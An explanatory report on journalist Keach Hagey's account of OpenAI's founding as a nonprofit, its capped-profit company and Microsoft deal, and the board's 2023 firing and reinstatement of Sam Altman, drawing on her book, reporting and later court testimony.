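# Keach Hagey on OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance, Capped-Profit Structure and Microsoft Partnership

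## Who is Keach Hagey, and why did OpenAI begin as a nonprofit?

Keach Hagey is an American journalist at *The Wall Street Journal* who wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The founders of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, set it up as a charity in 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 to 2025, the charity's board also controlled a for-profit company that took money from Microsoft and other investors. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was running the company again about a week later. Hagey has covered OpenAI since early 2023. She thinks the firing showed that a business underneath a charity "doesn't hold", as she told Andrew Keen on his podcast Keen On America in May 2025.

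### The reporter and the book

Hagey came to AI from the media business. After earning two English degrees at Stanford, she worked for *The Village Voice*, CBS News, *The National* in Abu Dhabi and *Politico*, and then covered television companies for the *Journal*. She was on the team that broke the Facebook Files, a *Journal* series that won a George Polk Award. Her first book, *The King of Content* (2018), is about Sumner Redstone's long fight to keep control of Viacom and CBS, so she had already written about a struggle for corporate control before she covered OpenAI.

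In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin published a profile in the *Journal* titled "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader". The profile grew into the biography, according to the Free Beacon's review of the book, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. When the board fired Altman that November, Hagey and other *Journal* reporters reconstructed the dispute in "Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI". Before the book came out, the *Journal* ran an excerpt that covered the dispute at greater length. In *OpenAI #12*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the excerpt by far the best-researched and most complete piece on what had happened, though he thought a few important questions remained open.

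*The Optimist* rests mostly on interviews. The publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *The Optimist*, gives the number as "more than two hundred", while a library catalogue's description of *The optimist* gives it as more than 250. The interviewees include Altman's family, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues and investors. Hagey also spent hours with Altman, who did not want the book written and objected that a biography credits one heroic figure with the work of many. An unsigned chapter-by-chapter summary posted online, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, reports that objection and adds that Hagey also drew on internal emails and board documents.

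Reviewers mostly trusted the result. Tim Wu, writing in *The New York Times*, called the book "deeply reported" and no hagiography, according to Book Marks' *The Optimist*, a digest of reviews. Access on this scale helps establish who met whom, in what order, and what they told one another, but it is less useful for establishing motive. By the time Hagey asked about 2015, many of the people involved had money, a reputation or a lawsuit at stake in how the story was told, so even a reason that several of them gave may be one they settled on afterwards. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, praised Hagey's work in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, but thought that nobody had yet reached a definitive understanding of the allegations behind Altman's firing. The book came out on May 20, 2025, so Hagey's views on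 anything later come from articles and interviews.

### What makes a nonprofit different

Shareholders own an ordinary company, elect its directors, collect its profits and can sell their shares. The directors usually owe them a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for what it does, pay good salaries and end the year with money left over, but it must use that money for the purpose stated in its founding documents and cannot distribute it to directors or donors. Its directors owe their duty to that purpose, and on many nonprofit boards they also choose their own successors. Nonprofits, including most universities and hospital systems, make up roughly 4 percent of the American economy, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025).

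A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they squander its assets. The public bears the loss and mostly never finds out. American law makes state attorneys general responsible for oversight. They can investigate a charity, take it to court and object when it tries to move its assets out of charitable use. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. For a long time this oversight looked like a formality. But Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned on the issue, says in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI* that the company proposed a restructuring in December 2024 that would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that made grants, and that both attorneys general rejected it. Hagey, talking to Keen, likewise credited the two attorneys general with putting "the nail in the coffin"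 of the plan.

A new nonprofit research laboratory cannot sell shares to raise money, so it depends on donors. It also cannot offer its researchers stock, which is how small employers in Silicon Valley compete with large ones for talent.

### The founding in 2015

Hagey's explanation of why people who knew start-ups well chose a nonprofit begins with fear of Google. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders said openly that they were after AGI, and it also had a strong team in Google Brain. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young start-ups. In early 2015 he published essays that described superhuman machine intelligence as a profound threat and called for regulation. He was also having regular dinners with Elon Musk. According to the unsigned summary of the book, they discussed Google's lead and how little they trusted governments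 to act in time. If nobody could stop the technology, the remaining questions were who would build it and under what structure. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a nonprofit in charge.

Hagey has given the same motive elsewhere. The notes to a radio interview with her, *The Founding of OpenAI*, describe OpenAI as a safe, non-commercial counterweight to DeepMind.

The plan needed researchers, and Google had most of the good ones. At a dinner at the Rosewood hotel, Altman, Musk and several researchers discussed whether it was already too late to start an independent laboratory, and nobody could show that it was. Greg Brockman, an engineer who had helped build the payments company Stripe, offered to get the laboratory started, and he took a group of prospects to Napa so that they could imagine working together. The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a Google scientist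 and a central figure in deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Google made him an enormous counteroffer, and he nearly accepted it just as the others were about to announce the laboratory.

In Hagey's telling, the nonprofit form helped OpenAI recruit researchers. The founders could not outbid Google, but they could tell a researcher who was uneasy about one corporation owning AGI that at OpenAI nobody would own it. In On with Kara Swisher's *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence* (2025), Hagey and Karen Hao, the author of a rival book on OpenAI, discussed how Altman used the nonprofit status to attract both researchers and Musk.

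Altman remembers the pitch differently. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), he was asked how OpenAI had hired so much talent with so much less money, and he answered that the pitch was "just come build AGI". He explained that so few people took AGI seriously at the time that the idea filtered out 99 percent of the world and left the original thinkers. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because DeepMind was making the same offer with Google's money behind it. The difference was that OpenAI had no owner. Altman also gave this answer while OpenAI was trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control, which gave him some reason not to mention the nonprofit.

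The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 at NIPS, the year's main machine-learning conference, with promises of $1 billion from Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston and others. Work started in Brockman's apartment in January 2016. OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a line the journalist Kelsey Piper quoted in *Vox*. In the launch announcement, the founders also said they would encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

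### Doubts about the motive

Two people who knew Altman well were not sure that principle explained the choice. Michael Moritz was a partner at Sequoia Capital, the venture firm that had backed Altman's first company, Loopt. He thought a nonprofit seemed foreign to Altman's nature. Paul Graham, the Y Combinator co-founder who had picked Altman to succeed him, later suggested that a nonprofit was a practical necessity because Altman was still running Y Combinator. The unsigned summary paraphrases both men, so their exact words could be milder or sharper.

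Moritz's doubt is a judgment of character that looks more convincing in hindsight. Graham's explanation is more useful because we can check it against other facts. The head of an investment firm who founds a commercial start-up on the side has to explain a conflict of interest to his partners. He has much less to explain if he sponsors a research charity. Altman had already created a nonprofit arm at Y Combinator, called YC Research, for projects such as a study of universal basic income, and OpenAI started inside it. Hagey told Keen she thought Altman treated a nonprofit as somewhere to "hash out your ideas" and let pet projects grow, which fits Graham's explanation rather well.

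Graham is not a disinterested witness, however. Gruber (2026) pointed out that YC Research seeded OpenAI and asked whether Y Combinator still holds a stake, which could be worth billions of dollars at OpenAI's valuation. If it does, Graham has good reason to speak well of the company, which makes his remark a little easier to believe because it makes OpenAI's founding sound less noble.

Neither doubt shows that the idealism was fake. Researchers acted on it when they turned down Google's money, and Altman went on making the argument for years. In 2020 he said that a successful AGI project might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the remark in its case against the later restructuring. Most likely,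 the nonprofit suited Altman's position at Y Combinator and helped with hiring, and he and his recruits also believed in it. In 2015 these reasons did not yet conflict, so no one had much need to work out which mattered most.

### Effective altruism and the Charter

The $1 billion was a pledge, and OpenAI kept looking for other backers. The Obama administration had shown some interest in funding large-scale AI research, but that ended with the 2016 election, and OpenAI never got meaningful government support. Open Philanthropy did donate. The foundation has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The movement grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the global poor, and its early organisations used evidence to compare charities. Part of the movement then turned to the distant future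 and concluded that preventing human extinction was the best use of money and talent. It considered advanced AI a major threat.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was 3 percent of the funding the founders had announced at the launch. An investor with 3 percent of a company could expect some reports and a small vote. But a nonprofit has no shares, so it gives a donor influence through a seat on the board, and each OpenAI director had a full vote on everything, including who ran the organization. People with ties to the effective altruism movement were still on the board in 2023.

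According to the summary, Hagey treats the grant as a turning point at which OpenAI took on a philosophy along with the money and began to hedge on its promise of openness. The timing fits that reading, but Altman's original plan already allowed for withholding research on safety grounds before Karnofsky was involved.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its principles in a short document, the OpenAI Charter. Its best-known sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which critics were quoting against the company by the time of Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (2023). OpenAI also promised to limit conflicts of interest among its staff and backers that could get in the way of broad benefit. It would consider its mission fulfilled if someone else built safe AGI with its help. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to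 AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting it, because it worried about a late race in which nobody had time for precautions. The notes to an earlier Keen On America episode with Hagey point out the irony that OpenAI then started an arms race itself by releasing ChatGPT.

These are unusual things for a technology company to put in writing, but they had no obvious enforcer, since humanity cannot sue. An attorney general can hold a charity to its legal purpose, but the Charter was a statement of principles that OpenAI had written for itself. Whether anyone acted on it depended on who sat on the nonprofit board and how seriously they took it. In the sentence after the one about humanity, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources", and within a year its leaders had decided that donations would not supply them.

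## How did the capped-profit company and Microsoft's investment work?

### Why donations fell short

By its own count, OpenAI received only about $130 million of the $1 billion that its founders had announced, according to the article *Non-profit motives*. Musk, the biggest early donor, gave an estimated $38 million to $44 million, GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm became one of OpenAI's first investors, has said that Musk committed a billion dollars himself and then "reneged because he wanted to be in control" (Fortune, 2026). But the founders had presented the billion as a joint promise at the launch, and Khosla had an investment to defend.

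The founders had also misjudged what the research would cost. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that massive clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017, when OpenAI was training AI to play the competitive video game Dota 2, he reported that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, within a month or two. In July he estimated that going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost up to $12 million for the hardware, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) selected and published these emails during its legal fight with Musk, but Sutskever wrote the estimates before the two sides fell out.

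OpenAI could afford a bill of $18 million, but not one that kept growing exponentially, as Sutskever expected it to. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth, so it was not close to bankruptcy when it stopped relying on donations. Its leaders wanted to keep pace with Google, which was much more expensive than staying in operation. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for computing. Researchers were expensive too. Sutskever alone earned more than $1.9 million in 2016.

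For a while OpenAI got its computing cheaply because cloud companies wanted to be associated with it. Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, and in 2016 Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. GeekWire found these terms in a collection of more than 200 documents, many of which became public only after Hagey's book was published. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers for the Dota project. Microsoft's cloud executives decided this would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google, the company its founders had set out to counter.

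In a March 2026 *Journal* article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Hagey and Jin wrote that Brockman suggested during the same months that OpenAI raise money by selling AGI to governments. He had in mind the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, thought that selling it to Russia and China amounted to treason and considered quitting.

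### The dispute with Musk

In the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the equity, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. He also wanted to be chief executive. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected that to change quickly. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

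Five days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also wrote that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and noted that his reasons had changed. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but eighteen months later he was running a for-profit company underneath it.

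In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla. Brockman replied that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI published the correspondence to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit. The emails do show that, but they also show Brockman knew that OpenAI could lose the moral high ground by becoming one.

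Musk left in February. OpenAI said publicly that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest, but did not mention the fight over control. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who already supported OpenAI, then put in more money, according to *AI Valley* (Rivlin, 2025). Musk thought donations on this scale were useless, writing that December, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

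### Inside OpenAI LP

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, then about 100 people, into a new company called OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits but have little say. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI later put other companies between the nonprofit and the business, but the nonprofit board stayed at the top, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes.

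That board had eight members in 2019. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. The other five were Hoffman, Zilis, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, and the initial round raised $100 million, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*.

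OpenAI wrote two rules to stop directors from serving their own investments. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time. Only those without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay money out. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the rules applied to Hoffman, whose foundation had invested but who would not personally collect the profits.

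The board had unusual power over investors. It could pay them nothing for years, because OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest all its profits until it had created AGI. Altman wrote in a 2022 draft reply to a complaint from Musk that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. In a later version, it advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

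Investors accepted this because they could still become extremely rich. OpenAI capped what first-round investors could receive at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected the caps in later rounds to be lower. A firm that invested $50 million in the first round, for example, could receive at most $5 billion. If its stake earned $8 billion, the firm would keep $5 billion and the nonprofit would get the remaining $3 billion. If the stake earned $2 billion, the firm would keep all of it.

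So the cap would matter mainly if OpenAI became extremely valuable. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it would create value "orders of magnitude" beyond what it owed investors and staff, and nearly all of it would go to the nonprofit. If it became only a very successful technology company, its first investors would earn about as much as they would have elsewhere. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called the capped-profit company "chimerical" and asked what switching sectors "willy-nilly" meant for the commitments OpenAI had made as a charity.

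Hagey traces Altman's taste for such arrangements to his father, Jerry, who spent his career devising ways to bring private capital into affordable housing. The unsigned review *The optimist* describes this connection as one of the more original things in the book. The influence is plausible, though OpenAI's need for money would probably have led its leaders to some kind of hybrid anyway.

### Why Altman held no equity

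Altman took no equity in the new company. In their 2023 *Journal* profile, Hagey and Jin attributed this to his wariness of profit as an incentive in AI development. The Profile's *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader* quotes him telling them that he enjoyed watching scores go up like anyone else, but "I just like not having that be any factor at all."

The board's rules didn't require Altman to go without a stake, since as many as three of the eight directors could have held one. But with a stake, he couldn't have voted on payouts or on any other matter where investors' interests conflicted with the mission, so going without one gave him more say as a director. It also made him easier to remove, at least formally, because founders usually protect themselves with voting shares. Hagey and Jin wrote that he had no "direct" stake, so he could still have an indirect one through an investment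 fund such as Y Combinator's, if that fund has a stake.

### The rising cap

OpenAI later changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, according to *Non-profit motives*. Evidence from the Musk trial confirms a similar increase for Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by early 2023. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board in a memo that the target return on this money was $92 billion, about seven times the investment. The target would also rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 percent a year until OpenAI had paid it, California Insider reported.

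A cap that rises 20 percent a year doubles in slightly less than four years, before any adjustment for inflation. If OpenAI had paid nothing in the meantime, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would have grown to about $191 billion after four increases and roughly $3.5 trillion after twenty.

In the earlier example, a cap of $5 billion would reach $8.64 billion after three increases. The investor could then keep the whole $8 billion, and the nonprofit would receive nothing instead of $3 billion. A cap that grows like this only limits an investor whose stake grows by more than 20 percent a year for a long time. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, when the increases had barely started. But the decision to add the increases had already weakened the promise of 2019, and OpenAI made that decision while the nonprofit board was in full control.

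### Microsoft's money, 2019 to 2023

The review *The optimist* says that Hagey gives the Microsoft deal too little scrutiny. Court records now provide much of the missing detail, and show that Microsoft wasn't keen at first. In early 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". When he heard in March that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered whether its big donors knew, because he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

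A year later Scott studied the gap between Microsoft and Google in training AI models and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own systems, but Nadella and Scott preferred OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, was the most promising approach.

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return it received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Some of the cash would come back to Microsoft as payment for its Azure cloud service. OpenAI told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the first round and declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's return. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the maximum payout was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and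 wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Azure to bring in far more than the investment would.

Microsoft's next investment, of up to $2 billion, came in March 2021, but neither company announced it until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022, the goal people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Murati testified that Altman had called this target important for keeping Microsoft's money coming. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

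By then Microsoft could earn money from OpenAI through payments for Azure, a share of profits, and a return on its equity, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of the trial. Michael Wetter, who works on acquisitions and investments at Microsoft, said the company had collected about $9.5 billion in total revenue through the relationship (Quartz, 2026). Nadella insisted that the risk had been real and that the return could as easily have been zero.

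### The licence and AGI

Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and from then on Microsoft would have no right to the new systems. OpenAI used its Charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and repeated it on a web page about its structure, which CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted in 2023.

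In principle, this gave the board great power. If OpenAI built the most valuable technology in history, its directors could pay investors up to their caps and keep the technology for the public. But people can argue for years about what counts as "most" valuable work, and a company with billions at stake would have a strong incentive to do so. Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs something more concrete.

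In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The figures from the trial support that total. Microsoft's target was $92 billion, and a first round of $100 million with a 100-times cap adds $10 billion, for a total of $102 billion.

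If the report is right, Microsoft would lose its licence only once OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. That is a reasonable protection for an investor, but it is very different from what OpenAI had told the public, that a board with a duty to humanity would judge what its systems could do. The exclusion lasted in various forms until April 2026.

### Could OpenAI refuse Microsoft?

In emails to Kahn, Brockman defended the 2019 deal as consistent with OpenAI's founding ideas, because the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said licensing was a way to pay for research, and that OpenAI wouldn't license anything if doing so would go against its mission. Microsoft also had no seat on the nonprofit board. Brockman said it was entitled to one but hadn't used that right.

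However, a legal right to refuse is worth less to a company with no alternative. Microsoft provided most of OpenAI's capital and had the exclusive right to run its computers. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls Microsoft a "powerful investor-supplier". The combination matters more than either role alone, because an unhappy Microsoft could decline to invest more money and also make it harder for OpenAI to use the money it already had. Aspan (2023) argued in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* that the side with the money usually wins when a nonprofit's purpose conflicts with profit.

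Microsoft also had formal power. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the capital, so it could block any of them alone. Three months before the memo, OpenAI had said publicly that it would keep the Charter's promise to help a like-minded rival, even if that meant a merger that left investors with nothing. After the Microsoft deal, such a merger would need the consent of Microsoft, which had the most to lose from it.

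Microsoft could use its veto to stop OpenAI from reorganizing or merging, but not to choose the chief executive or compel OpenAI to release a product. Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In a 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would end up like IBM, which had helped make Microsoft's fortune in the 1980s, and that OpenAI would be the next Microsoft.

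Brockman was right that OpenAI could formally say no, but its leaders had less and less reason to want to. When Amodei left at the end of 2020, he wrote a memo dividing AI companies into those that served the market and those that served the public good, and he put OpenAI in the first group. He was not a neutral judge, since Hagey and Jin trace his departure as much to quarrels over power and credit as to principle. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would focus exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and in January 2023 Nadella was texting Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT subscriptions. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers ChatGPT had.

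## How did the structure shape the firing of Sam Altman, in Hagey's account?

The nonprofit board's strongest power was that it could fire the chief executive without anyone's permission. On November 17, 2023, at the start of what OpenAI employees call "the Blip", four of the six directors fired Altman. Four days later OpenAI announced that he was coming back and that three of those four were leaving the board.

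### How four votes became a majority

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and Mowshowitz counts five of them as loyal to Altman, even without including Sutskever. Three of the five left that year: Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman. The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre. The departures gave Sutskever and the three outsiders a majority on the board, where previously they would have been outvoted.

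The directors had to choose any replacements themselves, and for about a year they could not agree. The outsiders wanted to add an expert in AI safety. Altman often rejected candidates and proposed his friends instead, according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary of an interview with Hagey. The deadlock did not hurt Altman while his allies were on the board, but it meant that nobody replaced them when they left. Mowshowitz considers Altman's failure to get them replaced an astonishing blunder, given how many qualified people he knew.

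Hagey wrote in her *Journal* excerpt that Sutskever had also been waiting for a moment when the board could replace Altman. He confirmed this in October 2025, when OpenAI's lawyer read him the sentence during sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had considered the idea for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

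### What cost Altman the board's trust

Hagey's March 2025 excerpt, "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", describes directors who kept discovering things that Altman had not told them or had described inaccurately.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors about that either, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt. These failures were more serious at OpenAI than they would be at most companies because the directors' job was to put safety ahead of commercial interests, and they couldn't do that if the chief executive misreported the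 safety reviews.

In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance that profits from the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, were not going to OpenAI's investors. The board took months to establish that Altman personally owned the fund, according to Al-Sibai's account of the excerpt in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Altman said that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, and that he didn't benefit from it. This may all be true, but the board's rules on conflicts of interest worked only if directors knew who owned what, and Altman had told Congress that he had no financial stake in OpenAI.

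The board had also received no notice of ChatGPT's launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Altman answered, in documents from the Musk lawsuit, that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

The last dispute was about Toner herself. In October 2023 she and her co-authors published an academic paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to encourage. Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI, then tried to get her off the board. He told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, but the directors learned from talking to each other that McCauley had never said this.

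Sutskever had some sympathy with Altman's complaint, testifying that he found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing Toner. So the directors could agree that Altman had misled them without agreeing about the paper. Mowshowitz thinks this lie alone justified the firing, because Altman told it to gain control of the people who were supposed to supervise him.

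### Murati's screenshots

At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which said on its first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three directors in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, by then chief technology officer. In one example, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need to put a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, through the joint safety review. When she checked, the lawyer in question denied saying so. Murati also told Toner that Altman had brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share her feedback with the board.

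The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted he hadn't spoken to the lawyer, or to several other people he named, because it "didn't occur" to him. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review after all. He had believed Murati completely, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati has since given some of that evidence herself. At the 2026 trial, she testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive and described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*. But she had wanted him to stay, and Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she called her concerns "completely management related". Altman denied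 being dishonest.

### How the board lost

The four directors signed the termination on November 16 and told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. Altman found out at noon the next day, on a video call he took in a Las Vegas hotel room. The directors' public statement gave only one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

At a staff meeting two hours later, an employee asked whether staff would ever learn what Altman had done, and Sutskever said no. The executives then spent about 40 minutes pressing the directors for an example. The directors refused, citing legal reasons, then came back a few hours later and said Altman had been so deft that they couldn't give one. Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin reported these exchanges within days in *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (2023). Mowshowitz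 concludes from Hagey's later excerpt that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source. By Saturday she was at Altman's house, helping to plan his return.

The staff also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at almost $90 billion, and the firing froze the sale. On The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* (2024), a podcast series about OpenAI, Hagey said employees found Altman inspiring and enjoyed their work, but were also "all about to become very rich".

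Microsoft gave OpenAI's team another place to work. Murati had called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary and were ready to register it on Monday morning. GeekWire found in the court records that Microsoft had calculated it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's team, matching their pay and the shares they would lose. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman.

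Overnight, employees wrote an open letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. He later testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

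Over the weekend, the executives warned the directors that OpenAI could collapse. Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath and thought she had put it even more directly.

Toner's answer was a sound reading of the Charter, since a board with a duty to humanity has to be willing to close a company that endangers humanity. But the directors never claimed that OpenAI was such a danger. In a memo on Sunday night, they told staff that the firing was "not about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances". A collapse also wouldn't have stopped the work, because the same researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and wasn't controlled by a charity. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that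 in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

The directors did look for another way to keep OpenAI going. That same weekend, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, but he remembered the others as much more open to it, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he couldn't say what they were. Even if Anthropic had been willing, Microsoft could have used its veto over mergers.

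### Hagey's argument about power

In Hagey's account, OpenAI's investors couldn't vote on the firing or replace the directors who had made it. But OpenAI needed their money to keep building, and it needed its researchers even more urgently. If both had gone elsewhere, the board would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff and no way to pay for its computers, so it gave in. "Power is power," Hagey said on the podcast. "It seeps through." She argued that once enormous sums are involved, no governance structure will stop people with money from getting what they expect.

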